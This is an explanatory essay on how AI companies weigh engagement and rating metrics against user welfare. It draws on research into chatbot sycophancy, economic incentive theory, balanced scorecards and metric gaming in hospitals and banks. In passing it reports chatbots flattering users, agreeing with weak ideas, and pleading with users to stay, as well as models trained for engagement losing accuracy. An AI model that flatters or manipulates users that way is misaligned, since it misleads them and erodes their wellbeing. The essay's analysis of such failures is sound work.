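Companies still have reason to consider what people choose. A programmer or student usually returns to a tool because it worked last time, and they know far more about their own goals than a researcher reading a transcript does. A company that ignored use and ratings would have to rely on its staff's opinions about what is good for people, which can also be wrong.

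Users also notice real faults. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users had worked out their own ways to detect flattery, such as comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots or rewording a question to see if its opinion changed. One user proposed weak business ideas to test whether ChatGPT would object, and it kept agreeing. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how many users notice it. But complaints can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

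Deciding for users what serves them well also risks paternalism. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted affirming answers and felt that they helped. When testing their reward model, Sharma and colleagues counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering if the user was handing the judgment over to Claude. But a person who asks "am I wrong?" often just wants an opinion, as they might from a friend. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for such answers could reflect "a robust human desire to defer."

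This objection is strong when users and experts disagree about values, such as how much to rely on advice or how quickly to forgive someone. It is much weaker when they disagree about facts. If a chatbot tells a frightened person that their neighbors are spying on them, and the person gives a thumbs-up because they believe this false answer, the rating isn't evidence that their values differ from the researchers'.

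Return visits also depend on what else is available. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. The participants valued being able to talk immediately and without judgment, but many worried about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy. They kept using the chatbots partly because therapy was too expensive ("I can't pay the $200," one said) or hard to get.

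For someone in that position, coming back shows that the chatbot is better than the available alternatives, so taking it away could leave them worse off. But coming back doesn't show that the chatbot provides good support, or that a version that encouraged less dependence would help them less.

### When impulses and considered preferences differ

A theoretical model explains why the same rise in engagement can be good or bad for users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl to make the guest happy. But the guest may have wanted to stop and been unable to resist. The host would be less likely to make this mistake with a bowl of salad.

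The model describes someone looking at a series of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as what the person really wants. The model has four quantities:

- **v** is the average value of an item while the person still wants to be there.
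- The time needed for one item is worth 1 if the person spends it on something else.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the person moves on to the next one without thinking.

These assumptions lead to two formulas for a person who opens the app:

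expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted. The second covers the items they looked at after they would have preferred to stop, each wasting one unit of time. The table uses invented numbers, with v set to 1.5.

| Version of the app | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
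|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.80, p = 0.50) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Holds real interest longer (q = 0.83, p = 0.50) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.80, p = 0.67) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still (q = 0.80, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The second and third versions both increase session length from six items to seven, so they would score equally well in an A/B test of that metric, although one makes users better off and the other worse off. In the last version, the net benefit is negative, so the considered side decides not to open the app. Engagement can thus climb steadily until heavy users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

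The formulas also show that an improvement can leave session length unchanged. Increasing v makes each wanted item more valuable but doesn't change how many items the person looks at.

In this model, the considered side decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive side can only prolong a visit. That somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to pay more attention to return visits than to time spent, but only if people come back deliberately. If they open a chatbot out of habit, or because a notification tempts them, the impulsive side affects return visits too.

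The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people want whatever they spend time on. Removing the profit motive therefore wouldn't solve the problem. The model was designed for feeds of posts and videos, and it fits some uses of a chatbot better than others. A chatbot's promise of "one more thing" is a clear example of raising p. A good answer to a factual question fits less well, because it can end the conversation sooner.

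### Experiments that ran long enough

If people eventually react against a product that wastes their time, a longer experiment may show that treating them well is also good for business. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google found this with its search ads. Showing more ads raises revenue at first. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to click.

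To measure this learning, Google compared two groups of users on the same day. One group had seen the changed ads for weeks, and the other was seeing them for the first time. Both saw the same kind of page, so any difference in how often they clicked came from what the first group had learned.

A change that lowers clicks in a short test can raise them in the long run. Suppose a search page has four ads and people click each one 2% of the time, for eight clicks per 100 searches. Removing one ad immediately cuts this to six, so a company relying on a short test would reject the change. But if the remaining ads are better and the click rate slowly rises to 2.7%, the page ends up with 8.1 clicks and fewer ads. Google used its results to build a model that predicted long-term effects from short-term measurements, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

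Facebook had a similar experience with notifications, according to a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team called *Notifications: why less is more*. When Facebook sent people only the notifications they were most likely to care about, they used the app less at first. Over time, their use recovered and rose above its earlier level, and they were more satisfied. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after two weeks, it would have concluded that sending more notifications was better.

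These examples show that a short test can underestimate the value of treating users well. But companies like to publish such results, so they don't show how often the two goals agree. They also depend on people noticing that something is bad and changing their behavior. People can learn that ads are useless or that most notifications don't matter, but someone who has been persuaded that they were right in every argument may never learn otherwise, and even a year-long experiment would count them as a loyal user.

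### When can a company trust a usage metric?

A usage metric is most trustworthy when people can check the result themselves, as programmers can by running code. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's account of someone's marriage is much weaker evidence that the response served the user well, and a company that combines ratings from both kinds of conversation will no longer be able to tell which ratings are more reliable.

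If a chatbot pleads with users or teases them when they say goodbye, the extra minutes they stay are weak evidence that they wanted to. A company can check by removing the tactic for a random group of users, then asking both them and the users who still had it whether they were glad they had spent the time. It should wait a while before asking, since a flattering answer may still influence people when the conversation ends. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of extra information of this kind can help a company tell what sort of engagement it has.

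The test has to run long enough for people to change their habits. Even then, the company should examine the heaviest and most emotionally involved users separately, and it needs evidence besides their satisfaction. For a mental health chatbot, that could be a clinical questionnaire. Researchers could also check whether a relationship improved after advice about a conflict, and whether factual answers were accurate.

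## What does management research say about weighting several goals?

A company that adds clinical questionnaires or accuracy checks to its usage metrics has to decide how much each should count. A team's metric portfolio is the set of metrics the company uses to judge the team, along with the weight each carries in decisions. Economists and accounting researchers have studied such portfolios for decades, mostly in connection with pay. Economists ask how strongly an employer should reward the work it can measure when it can't measure the rest of the job. Accounting researchers have looked at what managers do when they have many measures and no fixed weights.

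### One task the employer can measure and one it can't

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both can be right, because a bonus affects both how hard people work and which parts of the job they work on. Moving effort from unmeasured to measured work is called effort substitution.

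In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure performance on one of them, with some error, but can't measure the other at all. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker keeps adding effort to the measured task until the next unit costs them as much as the bonus pays. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, the unmeasured one gets less of it. An employer that anticipates this will choose the bonus that creates the most value after subtracting the worker's effort and the burden of uncertain pay:

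best incentive = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × s² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

- **The best incentive** is the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance.
- **B₁** is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and **B₂** is the same for the unmeasured task.
- **C₁₁** and **C₂₂** describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.
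- **C₁₂** is how much an extra unit of one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete, zero if they are unrelated and negative if doing one makes the other easier.
- **r** is the worker's dislike of risk.
- **s²** is the variance of the measurement error, or how much luck affects measured performance.

The formula depends on the assumptions that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and that the worker's dislike of risk doesn't change with their wealth. It also depends on the employer being indifferent to risk, each extra hour of work being harder than the last, and the worker doing some of the unmeasured task without a bonus for it, as most teachers would.

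The table sets B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r to 1.

| Case | Best incentive with noisy measurement (s² = 1) | Best incentive with perfect measurement (s² = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks don't compete (C₁₂ = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| They compete and are equally valuable (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 1) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| They compete and the unmeasured task is worth twice as much (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Each task makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5, B₂ = 1) | 0.86 | 1.50 |

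When C₁₂ is 0.5, every extra unit of measured work comes with half a unit less of unmeasured work. If unmeasured work is worth 2 per unit, the employer loses as much as it gains, so it should offer no bonus. If it ignored the unmeasured task and set the incentive at 0.5, then with constant values and steadily rising costs, it would get two-thirds of a unit more measured work and a third of a unit less unmeasured work. The worker would have put in more effort and taken on uncertain pay for no overall gain. If the unmeasured task were worth even more, the best incentive would be negative, meaning the employer should discourage measured output.

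Perfect measurement raises the best incentive in most of these cases, but it makes no difference when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much. A company that runs an A/B test on millions of people can measure retention very precisely, but that won't help with a quality the company doesn't measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze a more extreme case, in which a building contractor can spend time on finishing a home renovation promptly, which is easy to measure, or on attention to detail and helpful advice, which are not. They assume that the contractor finds an hour of either equally tiring and that a renovation done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for finishing early would then draw all the contractor's attention to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom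 reward punctuality while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can specify quality and check it.

Pay arrangements at fast-food chains also fit the theory. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, which gave them a very strong incentive to sell, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, while a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The comparison doesn't prove the theory, because franchisees may differ from people who take salaried jobs.

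The formula's risk term has less empirical support. It implies that incentives should be weaker where luck matters more, but studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not consistently found this, as Prendergast (2002) discusses in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*. Effort substitution doesn't depend on the risk term. Even if the measured task is measured perfectly, so that the risk term disappears, the best incentive still falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable.

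Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can restrict what workers do, or assign the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that dividing the work this way lets an employer reward measurable tasks strongly without drawing anyone away from the other tasks.

### Metrics that point away from the goal

Even a metric that covers the whole job may reward the wrong things, which economists call distortion. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (George Baker, 1992), a standard account, assumes that workers know which situation they are in and the employer doesn't, so a metric can reward the same action both where it helps and where it is useless. For example, praising a user's business plan may earn a chatbot a thumbs-up whether the plan is good or terrible.

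Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, present a simpler version that other economists developed. A worker can do two kinds of work, e₁ and e₂, which affect the employer's goal and the metric differently:

value = f₁ × e₁ + f₂ × e₂ + luck

metric = g₁ × e₁ + g₂ × e₂ + other luck

One can draw the pair (f₁, f₂) as an arrow that shows which mix of work raises value fastest, and (g₁, g₂) as an arrow that does the same for the metric. The angle θ between the arrows is the distortion. If neither side minds risk, then:

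best incentive = (length of f ÷ length of g) × cos θ

Suppose a chatbot team can work on accuracy or on friendliness. A unit of work on accuracy is worth 4 to users and a unit on friendliness is worth 3, so the value arrow has length 5. The table compares three possible metrics, each also of length 5. The last column shows the benefit after costs, as a share of what a perfect metric would achieve, if the cost of each kind of work rises with the square of the amount.

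| Effect on the metric of one unit of accuracy work, and of friendliness work | Angle | Best incentive | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +4 | 16° | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0 and +5 | 53° | 0.60 | 36% |
| −3 and +4 | 90° | 0 | 0% |

The metric in the last row falls when the team improves accuracy, perhaps because users dislike correction. A team that pursued it would make the chatbot friendlier and less accurate. The metric would keep rising, even though users would lose as much from the lower accuracy as they gained from the friendliness.

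Neither of the luck terms appears in the formula for the best incentive. A metric can therefore track the goal closely in past data and still be a bad target. Ratings and usefulness might both rise every September because students return with questions that a chatbot answers well, but that wouldn't show what happens when a team tries to raise ratings. Slingshot AI's evidence for using retention as Ash's target likewise doesn't show what happens when a team tries to raise retention.

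A second metric can correct the first. If the team has a friendliness metric (0 and +5) and adds an accuracy metric (+5 and 0), weights of 0.6 and 0.8 reproduce the value arrow exactly. The weights don't need to be precise. Equal weights achieve 98% of the possible benefit if the team also gets the overall strength of the incentive right. But if friendliness counts nine times as much as accuracy, the share falls to 47%, only a little better than having no accuracy metric. Budde's *Performance Measure Congruity* shows more generally that, in theory, a suitably balanced set of measures removes distortion.

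### The case for a balanced scorecard

The best-known way for companies to combine measures is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. It groups measures under four headings: finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. A clothing chain's scorecard might include return on sales, repeat sales, average markdowns and hours of training per employee. *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (Gagne, Hollister and Tully, 2006) gives these examples and cites an estimate that about 40% of the 1,000 largest American companies had adopted the method by the end of 2000.

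Accounts record how a company has performed, while skills, service and new products help determine how it will perform later. Kaplan and Norton (1996), in *The balanced scorecard*, argue that managers needn't see the measures as requiring "complex trade-offs", because a good scorecard links them by cause and effect. In their account, investment in training, information technology and better products eventually improves financial results. OpenAI similarly argues that helpful answers lead to subscriptions. If every causal link holds, a company that improves the earlier measures will also raise its revenue.

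Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, doubts that companies can count on this. Across large numbers of firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are only weakly correlated, and some of the correlations are negative. Meyer accepts that this is a reason to track several measures, since one would be enough if they all moved together. But it also means managers will often have to choose between them. Weak correlations across firms don't rule out a causal chain inside one firm, especially if the effects take years, so a company that relies on such a chain needs to test it with its own data.

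Michael Jensen, a financial economist, raised a more basic objection in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002). He argued that managers who have several goals and no stated trade-offs between them have no goal at all. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises seven-day retention by 2% and the share of sycophantic answers by half a percentage point, while another changes neither. A team can use a scorecard that lists both numbers to rule out a version that is worse on every measure, but not to choose between these two.

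Jensen proposed that companies make such choices by asking which option does most for the firm's long-run value. A product team could use an overall evaluation criterion in the same way. OpenAI's new north star metric, time-discounted revenue, is close to what Jensen wanted, although revenue leaves out costs.

A single score is harder to construct than Jensen suggests. A company's value depends on its future cash flows, which, as Meyer points out, nobody can measure yet. Managers have to estimate them from current measures such as revenue and retention, so they still have to decide how much weight to give each one. A chatbot company's long-run value also reflects harm to users only to the extent that the company eventually pays for it through lost customers, lawsuits or fines.

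Kaplan (2012), in *The balanced scorecard: comments on balanced scorecard commentaries*, replied that academic critics often ignore how companies use scorecards to carry out a strategy. In an exchange that Meyer quotes, Kaplan said companies should hesitate to tie scorecards to pay until they trust the measures, which might take as long as a year. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that much of the benefit comes from the arguments managers have while choosing the measures. They quote the head of Mobil's US marketing and refining business, who said you could take its scorecard and "give it to a competitor and it wouldn't work."

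Kaplan and Jensen are partly talking about different uses of measures. Managers who want to understand a business can look at 16 measures without ranking them. But when they set a bonus or decide whether to launch a product, they have to reduce all the measures to one answer, and here Jensen's objection is hard to rebut. A company that launches the more sycophantic chatbot has decided that 2% more retention is worth at least half a percentage point more sycophancy, even if nobody at the meeting would describe the decision that way. If the company stated the trade-off beforehand, people could at least dispute it.

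### What managers do when they choose the weights

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied several years of a bonus plan at a large international retail bank. The bank gave supervisors a scorecard and let them decide how much each measure counted toward bonuses. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, supervisors put more weight on financial measures than on the others. They didn't favor the nonfinancial measures that best predicted later financial results, although a main purpose of a scorecard is to find and use such predictors.

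Supervisors also gave more weight to measures that had targets than to those without. Among financial and customer measures, they preferred objective numbers to subjective ratings. Some ignored items on the scorecard, brought in considerations that weren't on it, or changed their criteria from one period to the next. Staff complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

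This evidence comes from managers deciding real bonuses, but only at one bank, and it can't show that fixed weights would have worked better. According to a 2015 article described in a *Journal of Accountancy* summary of management accounting research, numerical weights on evaluation forms may make evaluators less likely to consider important circumstances outside an employee's control. Meyer adds that people will game a formula, while under subjective weighting they won't understand how their performance affects their pay.

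Experiments have also found that evaluators give more weight to measures that divisions share than to measures unique to one division. Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio (2000) gave 58 MBA students the scorecards of two divisions of a clothing company and asked them to rate each division's manager. Some measures, such as sales growth, appeared on both scorecards. Others, such as catalog sales for the division that sold work clothes, appeared on only one and reflected that division's strategy. According to Taylor's (2004) summary of the experiment, students gave better ratings when the shared measures were good, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect. Each student rated the divisions one at a time, so the bias doesn't require a direct comparison.

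The unique measures may have been easy to ignore because the differences were small. Gagne and colleagues point out that every result in that experiment beat its target, by about 6.5% in the poor condition and 10.6% in the good one. They repeated the experiment with results set 20% above or below target and analyzed the answers of 38 students. The students gave managers an average of 91 points out of 100 when all the measures were above target, 75 when only the unique measures were, 70 when only the shared ones were, and 69 when all were below target.

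On average, good unique measures added 13.5 points and good shared measures added 8.7. The experiment was small and the effect of shared measures is statistically uncertain, so it doesn't establish that unique measures have more influence. But it is good evidence that people will use an unfamiliar measure when the result is extreme enough. Gagne and colleagues changed both the size of the differences and whether results missed their targets, so they can't tell which change mattered.

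Explaining why a measure matters also changes how people weigh it. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard: Judgmental Effects of Performance Measures Linked to Strategy*, confirmed that evaluators generally rely more on shared measures, but those who knew how the measures related to the division's strategy relied more on the strategic ones. In two further experiments, reported in *The Balanced Scorecard: The Effect of Strategy Information on Performance Evaluation Judgments*, Humphreys and Trotman (2011) found that the bias toward shared measures disappeared only when people knew the strategy and every measure on the scorecard was linked to it.

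It is less clear whether scorecards make companies more successful. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) found that firms that used a broader set of measures than similar competitors had higher stock returns and were more satisfied with their measurement systems. Firms that used a balanced scorecard were also more satisfied, but using one had almost no association with economic performance. Both results are correlations, and successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement. The results may differ because a firm can track many things without adopting Kaplan and Norton's method, or adopt the method but ignore most of the measures, as the bank's supervisors did.

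Hoque (2014), in *20 years of studies on the balanced scorecard*, found little research on how organizations use their scorecards. Salterio (2012), in *Balancing the scorecard through academic accounting research*, thinks researchers in the line of work he and Lipe started concentrated too much on correcting people's biases and missed a chance to design information that suits the way people think. Experiments, many of them with students, have established the bias toward shared measures fairly well, but there is much less evidence about how often it changes important decisions inside companies.

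### Product teams and launch meetings

The theory of effort substitution applies quite directly to the people who build AI products. A team that spends a month raising retention can't spend that month studying its most dependent users. The team's incentives, which include bonuses, promotions, praise and access to computing power, can all depend on a metric.

No company could calculate the best incentive for such a team from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, since B₂ is the value of something the company doesn't measure. But the formula still implies that a company should use a weaker incentive when the neglected work is more valuable or competes more with the measured work for time. Sometimes the two don't compete. Making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, as Sam Altman asked in his "code red" memo, probably helps both retention and users, so a strong incentive for that work does little damage.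 An incentive to keep conversations going is riskier, because a team can pursue it by building features that make a chatbot hard to leave.

Staff may also look after unmeasured qualities without a reward, as teachers do. For example, OpenAI's Model Behavior team warned about HH, a version of GPT-4o, even though the metrics favored it. The strength of the incentive affects whether colleagues have time to investigate such a warning and whether managers want to hear it.

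Launch meetings are more like the bank's bonus decisions than like a worker dividing up a day, because the people at the meeting have many measures and usually no fixed weights. Retention and thumbs-up rates are objective numbers, are available for every version of a chatbot and often have targets. A tester's feeling that one version is slightly off has none of these advantages. If OpenAI's managers behaved like the bank's supervisors and the students, they would have given the testers' concerns too little weight in April 2025, and OpenAI says they did.

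The comparison with AI companies is limited because most of the experiments asked students to rate imaginary clothing managers, whereas the people who decide whether to launch a chatbot know their product and can ask questions. OpenAI's managers may also have had a defensible reason to trust an A/B test over an impression. Still, the differences that AI companies weigh are often as small as those in Lipe and Salterio's experiment. Everyone at a meeting can easily interpret a 1% gain in retention, but an equally small change on a new sycophancy test may mean little to anyone outside the team that built it.

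### Reward weights in a trained model

Unlike a worker, an AI model in training has no private cost of effort, no dislike of risk and no wage, so r and the C terms in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula have no direct counterparts. Nobody has to compensate a chatbot for results that vary with luck, and working on friendliness doesn't leave it with less energy for accuracy.

Its reward weights trade off anyway, because a single answer often can't score highest on everything. A correction that makes an answer more accurate may make the user like it less. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the best available answers satisfy:

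accuracy² + approval² = 1

Training pushes the model toward the answer with the highest weighted sum. If accuracy and approval each carry half the weight, that answer scores 0.71 on both. If approval carries 80%, the answer scores 0.97 on approval and 0.24 on accuracy. Approval has risen by 0.26 and accuracy has fallen by 0.46, because each further gain in approval requires a larger loss of accuracy as approval nears its maximum. If approval carries all the weight, it gains the last 0.03 and accuracy falls to zero.

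Meta's experiment with heart reactions had this general pattern, since helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts grew.

A quality with no weight in the reward doesn't necessarily disappear, because the model keeps its habits from earlier training unless training for a higher reward happens to change them. The math scores of Meta's AI characters, for example, fell over many rounds of training for engagement. A worker who neglects unmeasured tasks usually knows it and may feel bad or speak up. Engineers can't count on a model to do the same, so they have to test for the losses themselves.

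Weakening incentives also works differently in model training than in a contract. The homeowner can pay a fixed fee and ask the contractor to use good judgment, because the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work anyway. If engineers set every reward weight to zero, reinforcement learning has nothing to optimize, and if they halve every weight, the same answer still scores best. To make a metric matter less, they have to lower its weight relative to the others or stop training sooner.

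Engineers can train copies of the same model with different weights on the goals and compare the results, as Meta did with hearts. Employers lack this advantage because they can't repeat a year with the same staff and a different bonus plan. The comparison will show how much each set of weights worsens any quality the engineers can test.

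## How do people game metrics or mistake them for the goal?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, workers may neglect tasks that their employer doesn't measure, but they never falsify the results of a task it does measure. Real employees sometimes falsify results. They may also come to believe that the metric is the whole job, or lose the sense of duty that kept them doing the job well. People often call all of these gaming, but they have different causes, and a company that checks its numbers for fraud will find only the falsified results.

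| Failure | What happens | Is the metric still accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort substitution | People move effort from unmeasured work to measured work | Yes |
| Manipulation | People raise the number without making the improvement it stands for | No, or only on paper |
| Surrogation | People treat the metric as if it were the goal it was meant to represent | Yes, but they read too much into it |
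| Crowding out | A reward or penalty weakens someone's sense of duty | Yes |

Researchers described effort substitution long before economists modeled it. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway collected cases of performance measures that had backfired, and Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarizes several of them. One agency judged its employment interviewers by how many interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed and found jobs for very few applicants. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so toward the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

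Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Ridgway and Kerr relied mostly on examples, which show that the problem occurs but not how often. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) adds that later researchers too often reduced Kerr's idea of a reward system to incentive pay, as if measuring and paying for something were enough to get it.

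Ridgway also thought that a measure could affect people even when no reward was tied to it. When managers introduce a number purely for information, employees are still likely to think it defines what matters in their job, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. If he was right, a retention chart on an office dashboard could influence a product team even if nobody's bonus depends on it.

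### Targets in English hospitals

The National Health Service in England provides some of the best evidence on both gaming and the benefits of targets. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance trust, based on about 50 targets, a few of which were singled out as key. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production planning.

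Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but before the star ratings some managed only 40%. Within a year of the government making this a key target, even the worst service reported almost 70%. The 75% target hadn't changed, so much of the improvement was probably due to the higher stakes.

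Some of these gains came at the expense of other patients. One major hospital met its waiting time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. An auditor checking the waiting times would have found nothing wrong, because this was effort substitution and the hospital really did see new patients sooner.

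Ambulance services also manipulated the figures. Inspectors found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally, the number of calls falls off gradually as response times get longer, but some services' records had a sudden spike at eight minutes.

When a service is close to its target, small changes to its records can decide whether it passes. Suppose an ambulance service reaches 73 of 100 emergencies in time and another five within nine minutes. If its managers subtract a minute from the recorded times for those five, they can report 78% and meet the target, although no ambulance arrived any sooner. A service that reached only 50 in time would still miss the target after the same change.

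Other hospitals technically followed the rules. Some left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the wait was timed from when patients entered. Hospitals also had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and at least one met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

Managers can also make a target easier before they start. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory director who far exceeded the plan would face a harder target the following year. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent." Google's 2018 dispute over "sandbagging" was about a similar tactic.

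Nobody knows how much of the improvement in England was real. Officially, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but a gap that large is hard to explain by memory alone. The studies Bevan and Hood cited found gaming in 7% to 33% of organizations. The government never checked the data systematically, even though much of it came from the trusts it was rating, and Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to check.

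### Waiting times fell anyway

There is better evidence on waits for planned operations, because no other part of the United Kingdom adopted the English system. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland. England's maximum wait was 18 months in 2001, and the government lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The researchers estimated the effect of the targets as:

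effect = change in England − change in Scotland

This calculation removes the effect of anything that changed waits equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more. The Office of Health Economics (2016) summarizes related work in which the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by six or seven percentage points.

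Propper and colleagues also looked for the harm that critics had predicted. Hospitals performed more planned treatment without treating fewer emergencies, and there was no sign that they put patients close to the deadline ahead of others. The quality of care didn't fall, and on some measures it improved. The researchers did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists more often under pressure, either by suspending patients who weren't ready for surgery, so that the time didn't count towards their wait, or by removing patients from the list entirely. Based on the available quality measures, the researchers concluded that this had not harmed patients' health.

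Hospitals had a strong incentive to make their published figures look good. The companion paper *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared results from published and unpublished data. Both showed that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland, though the size of the effect differed.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman found large reductions in emergency department waiting and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target.

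These findings are consistent with the story of the eye hospital, because national quality statistics mostly cover deaths and readmissions, and 25 people losing their sight won't affect them. But the comparisons are strong evidence that the improvement wasn't all an accounting trick. On average, the targets seem to have helped patients, though some trusts cheated and a few patients came to serious harm.

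Propper and colleagues suggest that targets work better when almost everyone agrees that performance must improve, because staff can then treat the target as a shared mission. English patients, doctors and politicians all thought the waits were too long. A shorter wait is also good for nearly every patient, whereas a longer chatbot conversation may be good for one user and bad for another.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

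The American bank Wells Fargo wanted its customers to use it for all their banking, and judged its progress by the number of products each household held. Branch staff had matching sales goals, and many met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized. The bank, which had already fired about 5,300 employees, paid $185 million in penalties to the bureau and other authorities. It later raised its estimate of potentially unauthorized accounts to as many as 3.5 million.

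In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals. Staff called many of the resulting practices "gaming".

Measurement was only part of the cause of Wells Fargo's problems, though a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021) argues that it was the real source. The bank's own investigation blamed a distorted sales culture and performance system together with aggressive management, which "created pressure on employees to sell unwanted or unneeded products to customers". A bank could count products per household for years without anyone forging a signature if managers responded to a low count by discussing what customers needed instead of threatening employees.

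The employees who invented accounts were manipulating the metric, since they knew that a secret credit card did nothing for a customer. If the executives took rising product counts as proof of strong customer relationships, they were surrogating, although that belief was also convenient for them.

Laboratory experiments confirm that targets can encourage this kind of lying. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon had people play a word game and report their own results. Some earned a bonus for reaching a target, some earned a fixed amount for each word, and others competed for a prize. All three groups were about equally productive, but the people with a target made significantly more false claims. Pay tied to a target creates a strong temptation to lie for people just below it. If ten words earn $10 and nine earn nothing, a person with nine words gains $10 by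 inventing one more, compared with $1 if every word pays $1.

### Do goals do more good than harm?

*Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) reviewed 35 years of laboratory and workplace research and found that people with specific, difficult goals consistently outperformed people told to do their best. A specific goal directs people's attention to what matters for reaching it, and they work harder and persist longer.

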